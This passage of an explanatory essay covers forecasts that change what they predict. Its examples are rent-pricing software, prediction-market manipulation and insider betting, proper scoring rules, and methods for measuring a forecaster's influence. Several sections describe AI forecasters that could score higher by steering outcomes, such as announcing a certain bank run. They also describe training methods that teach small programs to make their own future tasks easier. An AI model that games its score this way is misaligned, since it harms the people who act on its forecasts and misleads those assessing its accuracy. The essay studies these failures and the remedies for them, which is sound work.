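RealPage denies that its software inflates rents. It blames high rents on a shortage of housing, and points out that the software also recommends reductions and that landlords are free to reject its figures. The company says landlords accept fewer than half of its recommendations for new leases, but former employees told the news organisation ProPublica in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90 per cent. Even if the lower figure is right, the software could still raise rents, because a landlord who rejects a recommended $1,600 may charge $1,590 when they would have chosen $1,500 without it.

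The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and to train its models only on confidential data at least 12 months old. The age limit weakens the feedback from recommendations to training data but doesn't end it, since the older rents may still reflect the software's earlier recommendations. RealPage also agreed to change features that discouraged rent cuts and to accept an outside monitor. It paid no fine to the department and admitted no wrongdoing, so the case did not establish whether the software had raised rents.

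### Bets on events that someone can cause

Landlords who follow a recommendation change the rents it describes, but the software doesn't pay them for making it accurate. A prediction market can pay people directly for causing the event it forecasts. Its contracts are worth $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents suggests a chance of about 30 per cent.

People bet about $84,000 on which words would be said on an earnings call held by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase on 30 October 2025. Most of the money was bet on the prediction market Kalshi and the rest on its rival Polymarket. As the call was ending, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the bets, then read out "Bitcoin", "Ethereum", "blockchain", "staking" and "Web3". Every bet that those words would not be said lost. Armstrong later said he had done it spontaneously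 after a colleague posted a link to the market, and nothing suggests that he had placed a bet.

A speaker who did want to profit would make an accurate forecast impossible. Suppose someone can buy 10,000 contracts at the current price.

- **The price of "yes" is 10 cents.** The speaker buys "yes" for $1,000, says the word and collects $10,000.
- **The price of "yes" is 90 cents.** The speaker buys "no" at 10 cents, again for $1,000, stays silent and collects $10,000.

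The speaker does whatever the market has priced as unlikely, like the contrarian opponent who made retraining swing back and forth forever. In a real market, large bets on that outcome would move the price, which limits the profit and may alert other traders. The danger is therefore greatest when the bets are large and the person who controls the action can easily take it.

Trading on inside knowledge, moving the price and causing the predicted event each affect a market forecast differently, though public discussion often calls all three insider trading.

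| Conduct | Effect on the forecast | Effect on the event |
|---|---|---|
| Trading on inside knowledge | Usually makes it more accurate | None, unless someone reacts to the price |
| Moving the price | Makes it less accurate | None, unless someone reacts to the price |
| Causing the event | Makes the earlier forecast wrong | Decides it |

The most prominent case of betting on inside knowledge in 2026 involved Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before American forces captured him on 3 January, a Polymarket user bet about $32,000 that he would lose power, and won more than $400,000. In April, federal prosecutors charged an American soldier involved in the operation with using classified information to make such bets. The bets moved the price in the right direction, which is what a prediction market is for. But if Maduro's guards had been watching the price, the forecast might have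 warned them and put the operation at risk.

Someone who wants a candidate to look popular may buy contracts to raise the candidate's price in a prediction market, and accept the loss. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money. The effect on prices faded but was still visible 60 days later, and it was weaker in markets with more traders. Traders with real money at stake would have more reason to correct such a price, so manipulation would probably not last as long in a large commercial market.

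**Causing the event.** In February 2026, Kalshi announced that it had fined and suspended a candidate for governor of California who had bet on his own election. The bet was only about $200, and a candidate already has strong reasons to try to win. A candidate who bet on losing would be a more serious problem. Kalshi also announced that it had penalised a video editor who worked for the YouTube star MrBeast and had bet on the contents of videos. Kalshi treated that as a case of inside knowledge, but an editor may be able to change a video's contents as well as know them in advance.

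It can be easier to change the official record than the event. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a journalist at the *Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem. People who had bet on Polymarket that no missile would strike Israel that day then sent him death threats because they wanted him to write that air defences had intercepted it. The missile had already landed, but the bets depended on news reports, which gave them a reason to threaten the reporter.

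### The rules of 2026

American regulators already had rules against manipulation. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that event contracts on a regulated exchange fall under the Commodity Exchange Act, which also governs wheat and oil futures. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the Act. Futures traders have long tried to manipulate the thing on which a contract depends. MacKenzie describes nineteenth-century speculators in Chicago who bought grain futures and then tried to buy up all the physical grain, so that anyone who had promised to deliver some would have to pay whatever the speculators asked.

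This law is harder to apply to inside knowledge. A farmer may sell wheat futures because her own harvest looks good, and the market depends on people like her using what they know. American commodities law mainly forbids trading on information that someone obtained by deception or in breach of a duty. It is unclear how this applies to people who bet on their own decisions. Haque (2026) therefore argues in *Don't mention the rules* that the CFTC must redefine insider trading before it can regulate these markets effectively.

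The exchanges were the first to respond. In March 2026, Polymarket published rules against trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by people who could influence the outcome. Kalshi said it would block politicians and athletes from betting on their own contests. By June, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026), the platforms were hurrying to curb bets by people connected to the events. Such bans are easiest to enforce against people named in the contract, because a speechwriter, a teammate or a friend with a separate account is harder to find.

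In September, the CFTC's staff told exchanges to presume that a contract on whether someone will say a word or attend an event is open to manipulation, as Tupikova (2026) reported in *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation*. To list one, an exchange must make a stronger case than usual that the contract is safe. This addresses the Coinbase problem more directly than a ban on insiders would, because Armstrong changed the result without needing to place a bet.

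Bets about companies also concern the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market. *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 the SEC was monitoring prediction markets for insider trading and fraud, and that contracts on corporate earnings were raising new questions about which federal agency should oversee them. An executive who knows that profits have fallen could use that information to sell the company's shares or to bet against its earnings, and two different regulators oversee those markets.

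## Can a forecaster gain by steering the outcome?

Steering means choosing a forecast for its effect on the outcome and not only for its accuracy. A forecaster whom people believe may only have to publish a number to change the outcome, while someone who bets that a word will be said, and then says it, has to act in public. Whether a forecaster gains from steering depends on how the forecaster is rewarded or, for an AI model, on what its training reinforces.

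### Paying for honest forecasts

A proper scoring rule is a payment for forecasts that is highest on average for stating one's true belief, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. One common version is the quadratic rule. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a forecaster who announces a probability q receives

- 1 − 2(1 − q)² if the event happens
- 1 − 2q² if it does not.

A forecast of 80 per cent therefore earns 0.92 if the event happens and −0.28 if it doesn't. If the true chance is r, the average score is

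1 − 2r(1 − r) − 2(q − r)²

When the forecast has no influence, the forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when q equals r. Someone who believes the chance is 70 per cent expects a score of 0.58 from reporting 70 per cent, 0.56 from reporting 80 per cent and 0.40 from reporting 100 per cent.

The logarithmic rule also rewards honesty. It scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Developers use the same score to train language models to predict text.

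The middle term, 2r(1 − r), measures how unpredictable the event is. An honest forecaster gets an average score of 0.50 on a coin toss, 0.82 on an event with a 90 per cent chance and 1 on a certainty. This does no harm if the forecaster can't change r, but a forecaster whose forecast moves r can score higher by making the event more predictable.

### How influence breaks the guarantee

When the coin responded to its forecast, exaggerating lowered the forecaster's error. Even a one-point exaggeration would improve the score. The penalty for exaggerating is very small because it depends on the square of the error, and the gain from making the coin more predictable is about 15 times as large.

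Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied how far this problem extends. For the quadratic rule with two outcomes, their analysis implies that the forecast with the best average score, unless it is 0 or 100 per cent, satisfies

q − r = (q − 0.5) × slope

where the slope is the number of points by which the true chance rises when the forecast rises by one point. The best-scoring forecast is therefore correct only if it is 50 per cent or the slope there is zero.

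Other scoring rules have the same defect. For every strictly proper rule (one that gives a lower expected score to any forecast other than the honest one), Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case where people react only mildly and exactly one public forecast is correct, yet another forecast scores higher. They also show that such cases are typical. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability.

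Under the quadratic rule with two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast can differ from the true chance by at most half the steepest slope, where the slope is how much the true chance changes for each point of change in the forecast. A slope of 0.2 therefore allows an error of up to 10 points. The error reaches this limit if, with that slope, 87.5 per cent is the only forecast that stays correct once announced. The forecaster then scores best by announcing 100 per cent, which raises the true chance to 90 per cent.

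In their simulations with straight-line responses, the largest error matched this limit up to a slope of 0.5. With steeper slopes the errors shrank, but the forecaster's influence did not. If the slope is 0.9 and the correct public forecast is 60 per cent, the forecaster earns most by announcing 100 per cent, and the event then has a 96 per cent chance of happening. The forecaster's record would show an error of only 4 points, although the forecast had raised the chance by 36 points.

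### A forecast of a bank run

The steepest responses can also produce several correct forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the true chance of a run is

R(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The second part of the formula is zero when q is 10, 60 or 90 per cent, so these are the three fixed points. Any of them would be correct if the newspaper published it.

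| Announced chance of a run | True chance | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The honest forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent earn the same score on average, although the bank will probably survive after the first and fail after the second. The quadratic rule rewards predictability, regardless of which outcome is more likely.

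The AI scores highest by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the chance of a run to 94.6 per cent. It loses about 0.006 for overstating that chance, but gains about 0.078 over an honest forecast of 90 per cent because the outcome is more predictable. If it had to keep the bank's chances of survival high, it would do best by announcing about a 3 per cent chance of a run, which is also an exaggeration.

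The newspaper could add a bonus of 0.1 whenever the bank survives. An AI with no influence on the outcome would still do best by being honest, because the bonus doesn't depend on what it announces. Here the AI does have influence, and announcing 3 per cent would earn about 0.936, against 0.897 for announcing a certain run, so the bonus would usually save the bank. But the forecast would still be wrong, and the newspaper would have to decide in advance which outcome it wanted. That is easy for a bank run, but in a lawsuit the claimant and the defendant would want opposite bonuses.

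### Can a different rule restore honesty?

When there are only two outcomes, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the true probability as the client likes. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule under which the penalty for misstatement rises exponentially with the announced probability q, in proportion to e^(Kq), where K is a constant. The error of the best-scoring forecast is then at most S/K, where S is the steepest slope of the true probability as a function of the announced one. If S is at most 1 and the client will accept an error of one percentage point, K has to be 100.

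The stakes, however, become extremely uneven. With K at 100, the penalty for a small misstatement is about 17 million times as large when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is a half. A human forecaster would risk a fortune on some questions and almost nothing on others, and an AI model trained this way might learn to forecast well only where the penalties are large. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem. A looser guarantee reduces the unevenness. If the slope is at most 0.5 and an error of five points is acceptable, K can be 10, and the penalty at two-thirds is then only about five times the penalty at a half. But the penalty at one end of the scale is still about 22,000 times the penalty at the other.

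The exponential rule also leaves the forecaster with a preference among fixed points. It pays more for higher honest forecasts, so in the bank example the forecaster would prefer a forecast near 90 per cent. The client could reverse this preference by applying the same formula to the chance that the bank survives, and the forecaster would then prefer one near 10 per cent. Under any strictly proper rule for two outcomes, the best-paid honest forecast is either the highest or the lowest fixed point, so a forecaster who wants the highest pay will never choose 60 per cent.

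With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the client likes. The forecaster can then do more than raise or lower one number. If the outcomes are no run, a run that ends in a government rescue, and a collapse, the forecaster can also move probability from rescue to collapse. Under every rule, the forecast can change in some directions without changing what an honest forecaster would earn. Oesterheld and colleagues construct readers who respond to a misstatement in such a direction by shifting the true chances towards chances that earn the forecaster more.

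This theorem shows that some error is unavoidable, but not that the error is large. When people react only weakly, the unavoidable error in the proof is about 0.013 times the strength of the reaction. Even the best rule may have a much larger error, but nobody has shown how much larger.

Errors are larger under the ordinary quadratic rule. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and 1,000 randomly generated linear responses, of which 948 gave a result in time. The best-scoring forecast had an average error of 0.100, about the same as overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The median error was 0.076. Errors tended to be larger when the correct forecast was lopsided, and lopsidedness mattered slightly more than how strongly people reacted. Random responses may not resemble those of real depositors or litigants,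 so the simulation shows that sizeable errors are easy to produce but doesn't measure how common they are.

### Steering that nobody intended

All these results assume a forecaster who knows how people will react and picks the highest-scoring forecast. A developer could build such a forecaster deliberately by training it on each forecast's total score, including the part due to the forecast's influence. Ordinary training instead takes the outcome as given and moves the forecast closer to it. If the newspaper's AI started by announcing that a run was certain, runs would follow 94.6 per cent of the time, and training would bring the forecast down towards 90 per cent, even though exaggerating earns a higher score.

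Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when a seemingly harmless change to the training method undoes this protection. They call an incentive hidden if a system would score better by following it but its training never teaches it to. In their simplest test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the honest forecast for both is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying in the next round, which makes it trivial to predict. The program can therefore make its later task easier by accepting a worse score now.

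Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to make their own future tasks easier. That changed with population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that happened to make their future tasks easier scored well and were copied, so the population often learned to give up accuracy for an easier task. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made this more likely.

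An institution can also do this kind of selection by hand. An insurer might use ten forecasting models in ten regions and replace the least accurate ones each year with copies of the most accurate. If one model is accurate because its forecasts frighten claimants with unusual cases into giving up, the insurer will copy it to other regions without anyone intending to frighten claimants.

Another test showed that selection between copies isn't the only cause. A program chose repeatedly between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lost the program half a point immediately but earned it a full point in the next round. The researchers set the program to value only the current round, so it should always have defected. But with Q-learning, a standard method, it cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The program usually repeated its last action, so it tended to be cooperating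 when it received the reward for having cooperated before, and Q-learning attributed that reward to the current action.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping, in which they moved each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another program benefited from any change it had caused. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests, apart from some small populations with very frequent replacement. It did not work well in a simulated news service, where the program's recommendations could change readers' interests or drive readers away. There, population-based training made predictions more accurate sooner but also changed the readers faster. After a few hundred steps, the service typically had only one type of reader left.

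The simulations included these opportunities by design, so the results don't measure how often real systems find them. They do show that two systems with the same data and accuracy metric can differ in whether they learn to steer, a difference an auditor would miss by examining only the scoring rule.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists further ways steering could arise. A model might learn to search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores. Competition between companies could select for steering much as population-based training does. A model that learned only from past events, which its forecasts couldn't affect, might behave differently once it knows people will act on what it predicts. Nothing in that training data would distinguish a model that steers from one that doesn't.

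### Fines for misstatement

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* suggests paying forecasters a flat fee instead of paying for accuracy, with audits and a fine that grows with the gap between the announced and the true probability. Because the fee is the same whatever the forecaster announces, the forecaster can earn more only by reducing the expected fine.

Adding audits to a proper scoring rule doesn't fully remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose a forecaster would privately forecast 70 per cent, and the true chance moves a fifth of the way towards whatever they announce. Under the quadratic rule without audits, the forecaster does best by announcing 76.7 per cent. Audits with a heavy fine can bring that down to 70.7, but no finite fine can bring it to 70.

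But the auditor has to know the true probability, and a client who knew it would not need the forecaster. A court case happens only once, so its result can't show whether 60 or 75 per cent was the right forecast. The paper accepts this limitation and adds that it is unclear how anyone could fine an algorithm.

It also treats the private probability as the honest forecast, which can be a mistake. In the election with complacent voters, the fee-and-fine scheme would reward a pollster for publishing the private probability of 80 per cent, although publishing it would lower the chance to 69 per cent. The scheme removes the reward for steering in that case, but it doesn't produce a correct public forecast.

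### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a design for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. The design is meant to stop the oracle from raising its score by influencing the outcome.

1. The system makes a forecast.
2. A random draw decides, with a small probability, that nobody will ever see it.
3. If the forecast stays hidden, an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.
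4. If people do see it, the system receives nothing, however the event turns out.

The system can earn a reward only when its forecast has no readers, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as a diagram of causes and effects. No path leads from the actual world, in which people read the forecast, to the system's reward, so the system has nothing to gain by changing that world.

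The drawback is that published forecasts can be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody saw the forecast for a company, its profit was a fixed number. When people saw it, the profit was 70 per cent of that number plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, and only a public forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones.

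How much this matters depends on what the forecast is for. Suppose the bank would have a 20 per cent chance of a run if the newspaper published nothing. Publishing 20 per cent lowers the chance to 15.8 per cent, so the forecast is slightly wrong, but the AI had no reason to cause panic. A regulator asking for a warning may want this kind of forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the prediction to help prevent them, so they need to know what would happen without a warning. A depositor deciding whether to withdraw money after reading the newspaper needs the 15.8 per cent figure instead.

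The design is also slow. If one forecast in a hundred stays hidden, the system needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored examples. It is fragile too, because users must not look for the answer to a hidden question elsewhere. If they ask a second system and read its answer, the first system is no longer predicting a world without forecasts. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think that users would probably rephrase the question and ask again, because they would want the answer.

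They also describe two companies that each have such a system. Each system predicts as though nobody will read its own forecast, but accounts for people reading the other's. If both forecast semiconductor prices, each has to predict how people will respond to the other's forecast, and the only mutually consistent forecasts are fixed points. The pair therefore regains the influence that the design removed from each system. This would be the usual situation in a lawsuit where both sides use forecasts.

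Armstrong and O'Rorke also propose restricting the system to a short list of answers. This limits how elaborately it could manipulate a reader, but it would not have helped the bank, since a system that can answer only "run" or "no run" can still cause a panic.

### Paying forecasters to beat each other

A client can sometimes ask for a forecast of what would happen under each available choice. These forecasts take the client's reaction into account, but they give the forecaster another way to steer the outcome. Suppose a claimant can sue in court A, with a 50 per cent chance of winning, or in court B, with a 25 per cent chance, and will choose the court with the higher forecast. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster sends the claimant to A and earns an average score of 0.500. A forecaster who falsely gives A a 20 per cent chance sends the claimant to B and averages 0.625, because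 B's rulings are easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie, since the claimant never sues in A.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that when a client consults one forecaster and always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent the forecaster from gaining by steering the client's choice. Hudson's solution is to hire two forecasters and pay each one their own score minus the other's. The client believes the more optimistic forecast for each option.

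If both forecasters lie and give court A a 20 per cent chance, the claimant goes to B and each earns zero. If either one tells the truth instead, the claimant goes to A, where the honest forecaster scores 0.50 and the liar 0.32, so the honest one gains 0.18 at the liar's expense. Exaggerating B's chances doesn't work either, because the rival can gain by forecasting B correctly. Sending the claimant to the more predictable court raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from it.

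Hudson proves that if both forecasters know the true chances, the client chooses the best option in every equilibrium and the forecasts for that option are honest. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike and both forecasters alike, only this kind of zero-sum payment achieves this result. A developer is therefore unlikely to get this protection by accident.

He tested the idea on small neural networks with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. He deliberately trained them in a way that rewarded influence over the choice of action. A network trained alone became more accurate about the actions the simulated client took, but its forecasts across all actions eventually got worse, and the client stopped benefiting from further training. Training against a competing forecast prevented this behaviour, and also removed it from networks that had already learned it.

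The proofs assume that the forecasters have the same information, which is reasonable for two copies of one model but not for two law firms. In the experiments, the scheme still worked when the competing forecasts differed somewhat, but Hudson leaves a general proof to future work. The scheme also assumes that the forecasters care only about their scores. A forecaster with shares in the bank, or a friend among the defendants, might accept a worse score to change the decision.

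Another limit is that the forecast must influence the outcome only through the client's choice. This holds reasonably well for a claimant who keeps the forecast private, but not in a bank run, where thousands of readers each decide for themselves and no single client can ask what would happen under each combination of their choices.

### Which correct forecast?

Prediction markets also weaken the reward for steering, by dividing influence among many people. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a simplified market in which the public forecast is the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital, and each trader is paid separately under a proper scoring rule. Under the quadratic rule, a trader's error is at most half the slope multiplied by that trader's share of the capital. If the slope is 0.4, a trader with 1 per cent of the capital is wrong by at most 0.2 percentage points,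 and a trader with half the capital by at most 10. The market forecast is therefore close to a fixed point when all the traders are small. If one trader is large, the market forecast can be wrong even while the small traders predict the outcome accurately.

If retraining settles, it also does so at a fixed point, since each round takes the latest outcomes as given. But in the bank example neither method determines which of the three forecasts the newspaper will publish. All three are performatively stable, because retraining a model that announces any of them would leave its forecast unchanged. Near 10 per cent, raising the forecast by one point raises the true chance by 0.4 points, and near 90 per cent by 0.64, so small errors shrink. Near 60 per cent the true chance rises by 1.225 points, so they grow.

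A model that repeatedly adopts the latest true figure falls to about 10 per cent after 15 rounds if it starts at 55 per cent, but rises to about 89 per cent if it starts at 65 per cent. Two newspapers with the same method and the same readers could therefore end up with opposite forecasts that are both right, perhaps only because one's first training data came from a quiet year and the other's from a crisis.

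Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than a forecaster that picks the fixed point with the best score, because nothing systematically pushes the result towards predictability. That seems right for an isolated forecaster, but when people have opposed interests, someone else may steer the result. Suppose a speculator who has bet against the bank's shares buys contracts in a prediction market until the price of a run rises from 10 cents to 65. Normally, better-informed traders would profit by selling until the price fell back. But if depositors treat the price as a forecast and respond according to the same formula, informed traders will see that a run has become more likely than the price implies and buy instead. The price then rises towards 90 cents, and the speculator makes money on both the contracts and the shares.

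Someone therefore has to decide which correct forecast is preferable, or accept whichever one history or a speculator produces. Accuracy can't settle this, since 10 and 90 per cent are equally accurate. Hudson and Treutlein point out that asking an AI system to choose the better outcome for people brings back the problem oracles were meant to avoid, that of giving a machine the right goals. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest restricting forecasters that report fixed points to cases where there is only one fixed point and it is desirable. A newspaper could use the formula to check this for the imaginary bank, but there is no such formula for a real bank.

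### How well AI systems forecast in 2026

A forecaster can't steer an outcome much unless people trust it, and AI systems have recently become good enough to deserve some trust. In the summer 2026 round of FutureEval, a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that this difference was far from statistically significant. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot in the 2026 round.

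Other comparisons are at least as favourable to AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. In late August, a bot was also leading that summer's Metaculus Cup. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Most of the leading systems are specialised, but Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind.

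These results provide little evidence about steering, because a bot's entry in a tournament has almost no effect on an election or a central bank. The contest therefore neither rewards steering nor reveals it. To steer well, a system would have to predict how the outcome would change with each forecast it might publish. This would require conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists among the things researchers still need to test.

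No published experiment appears to have shown a language model steering an outcome through its forecasts. The evidence that trained systems can learn to do this comes from simulations with small networks and simple programs, such as those by Krueger and colleagues and by Hudson. Language models learn mainly from text about past events, which gives them no practice at changing outcomes. Further training that rewards a model for its forecasting score could teach it to steer outcomes, but only if its forecasts affected the outcomes during that training.

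An experiment to detect steering would have to allow for the fact that an honest forecaster should also change its forecast when it learns that people will read it. The pollster with the complacent voters, for example, should say 80 per cent in private and 73.4 per cent in public. A model would show signs of steering if its public forecast differed from what it expected to happen after publication, or if it consistently chose, from two forecasts that would each be correct once published, the one with the more predictable outcome.

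## How can an institution measure and limit the influence of its forecasts?

A forecaster can change outcomes without trying to, and you can't detect this influence from the accuracy of the forecasts. Suppose a company sells forecasts to people with compensation claims. It tells 100 clients that they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, and 70 of them win. It tells another 100 that they have a 30 per cent chance, and 30 win.

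The company could have produced this record by correctly sorting strong claims from weak ones. The same record could also have arisen if all 200 claims were equally strong, but the encouraged clients hired better lawyers and the discouraged ones barely prepared.

| | Clients told 70% | Clients told 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wins on record in both worlds | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Wins without forecasts, if the company sorts claims correctly | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
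| Wins without forecasts, if the forecasts make all the difference | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both worlds, with the same average squared error of 0.21. More records of the same kind wouldn't help tell the worlds apart, because they differ only in what would have happened without the forecasts.

### Telling accuracy from influence

The most reliable way to measure the influence of forecasts is to withhold some at random. The company records a forecast for every client, but a lottery decides which clients hear theirs. If clients who hear a forecast of 70 per cent win 70 per cent of their cases, while clients with the same forecast who don't hear it win only half, the forecasts are influencing the results. About 100 clients in each group would usually be enough to detect that 20-point gap, but detecting a gap of five points would take roughly 1,400 in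 each. The Dane County bail study and the Mexico City labour court experiment both used this kind of random assignment.

The comparison fails if forecasts also affect people who don't receive them. An insurer that buys the same forecasts might offer less to everyone with a weak-looking claim, including clients who received no forecast. Researchers would then have to randomise whole courts or towns, which leaves far fewer units to compare.

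An institution that can't withhold forecasts can measure their influence by varying them slightly. Suppose its forecast for many clients is 60 per cent, and it tells half of them 55 and the other half 65. If 59 per cent win after hearing the lower figure and 61 per cent after hearing the higher one, the slope of the response function is about 0.2 in that range. The slope determines whether retraining converges and how much a forecaster gains by exaggerating. But detecting a two-point difference takes more than 9,000 clients in each group, and the institution would be telling all of them figures it didn't believe.

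Past records can sometimes replace an experiment, for example when a computer failure leaves one week's clients without forecasts, or when one court gets new software a year before its neighbour. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) examines when ordinary records are enough. The institution must have kept each forecast alongside the facts of the case and the outcome. Even then, if the forecast is a smooth, fixed function of those facts, everyone with the same facts got the same forecast, and the institution can't use the records to separate the forecast's effect from that of the facts.

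Rounding can make a forecast's influence measurable. If a model reports only "low" or "high" risk, people just above and just below the boundary are nearly identical but get different labels, so a sudden jump in outcomes there points to the label's influence. Influence can also be measured when forecasts are much more jagged than the real pattern. If default risk falls steadily as income rises but the forecasts zigzag, matching zigzags in the defaults would be evidence of influence. These methods assume that forecasts change outcomes but not the facts that go into the model, so they are unreliable when applicants change those facts to get a better score.

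Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a test of whether Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts changed the outcomes it predicted. If the warnings led to effective help, pupils with a higher predicted risk of dropping out should have been more likely to graduate than similar pupils with a lower one. The study, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), found that the system ranked pupils accurately by risk. The system may have raised graduation rates slightly, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

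### Performative power

These tests measure what a forecast has done. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of what a forecaster could do. Performative power is the largest average change that a firm could cause in people's data by any action open to it:

P = maximum over actions f of the average over people u of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

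Here z(u) is a person's data under the firm's current conduct, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f instead.

Suppose the forecasting company has 1,000 clients, and the distance is 1 if a client changes their mind about suing and 0 if not. Raising every forecast by ten points would change 40 clients' minds, and lowering them all by ten points would change 70. The company's power is therefore at least 0.07, and some other action might show that it is greater. An investigator can set a lower limit by measuring any such effect, without knowing how the company's model works, what the company is trying to achieve or who its competitors are.

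Hardt and colleagues also prove that when a firm's performative power is low, steering people's behaviour gains it little over fitting its model to current data. In their market model, a monopoly that tailors its decisions to each person has the most power, and two firms with interchangeable services have none. A court's risk score is close to the monopoly case, since a defendant can't choose a court that uses a different score. But performative power is an average, so it can be low even when a few people are severely affected. If ten of 1,000 defendants go to jail because of a bail score, its measured power is only 0.01.

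*An Engine Not a Camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the performative power of search engines. A search ranking is a kind of forecast, because the engine puts first the results it predicts people will want. The background to the study was the European Commission's 2017 fine of €2.42 billion against Google's parent company for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

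The researchers built a browser extension that 85 volunteers used for their everyday searches over five months. For each search, it randomly left the page unchanged, swapped two results, or hid the advertisements or shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for users to notice, and the extension never stored their search terms. It recorded 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google.

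| Position of Google's top result | Share of clicks it received |
|---|---|
| First, as usual | 43% |
| Second | 24% |
| Third | about 16% |

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so several different orders would have looked correct in the click records. Google's own choice was still better than the alternatives, because it drew more clicks than they did when placed first. In searches with shopping boxes, the combination of adding advertisements and boxes and moving the top result down one place reduced that result's clicks by 66 per cent.

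The volunteers may not be typical because the researchers recruited them personally, although the Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in Britain. The changes were also deliberately small; an earlier experiment on Bing had ended after a week because users reacted to the poorer results. Outsiders could run the Google study without Google's help because people control their own browsers. A similar study of judges would need the court's cooperation, because only the court can change what they see.

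### Detecting feedback in a stream of cases

An institution may not know whether its model causes feedback. Its data may change because of a recession, a new law or the model itself, and ordinary monitoring software can't distinguish between these causes. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose testing for feedback by deliberately overriding the model.

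1. Divide messages into blocks by some feature, such as length.
2. Label alternate blocks "spam" and "not spam", like the squares of a chequerboard, whatever the messages contain.
3. After a fixed number of messages, swap the labels. Keep swapping at regular intervals.
4. Check whether messages of a given kind become more common while their block has one label and less common while it has the other. If they do, the labels are probably affecting what people send.

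In simulations of 100,000 cases, the test worked better with longer intervals between swaps, because the feedback had more time to build up. It worked less well when an ordinary model handled more of the cases. It also gave false alarms in up to 20 per cent of runs without feedback, although the statistical threshold was 1 per cent.

Arbitrary labels may be tolerable in a spam filter, but no court could label alternate groups of defendants dangerous as an experiment. The test also checks for changes in which cases arrive, so it could miss a bail score that makes some defendants more likely to reoffend without changing the mix of defendants.

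### Changing people and learning about them

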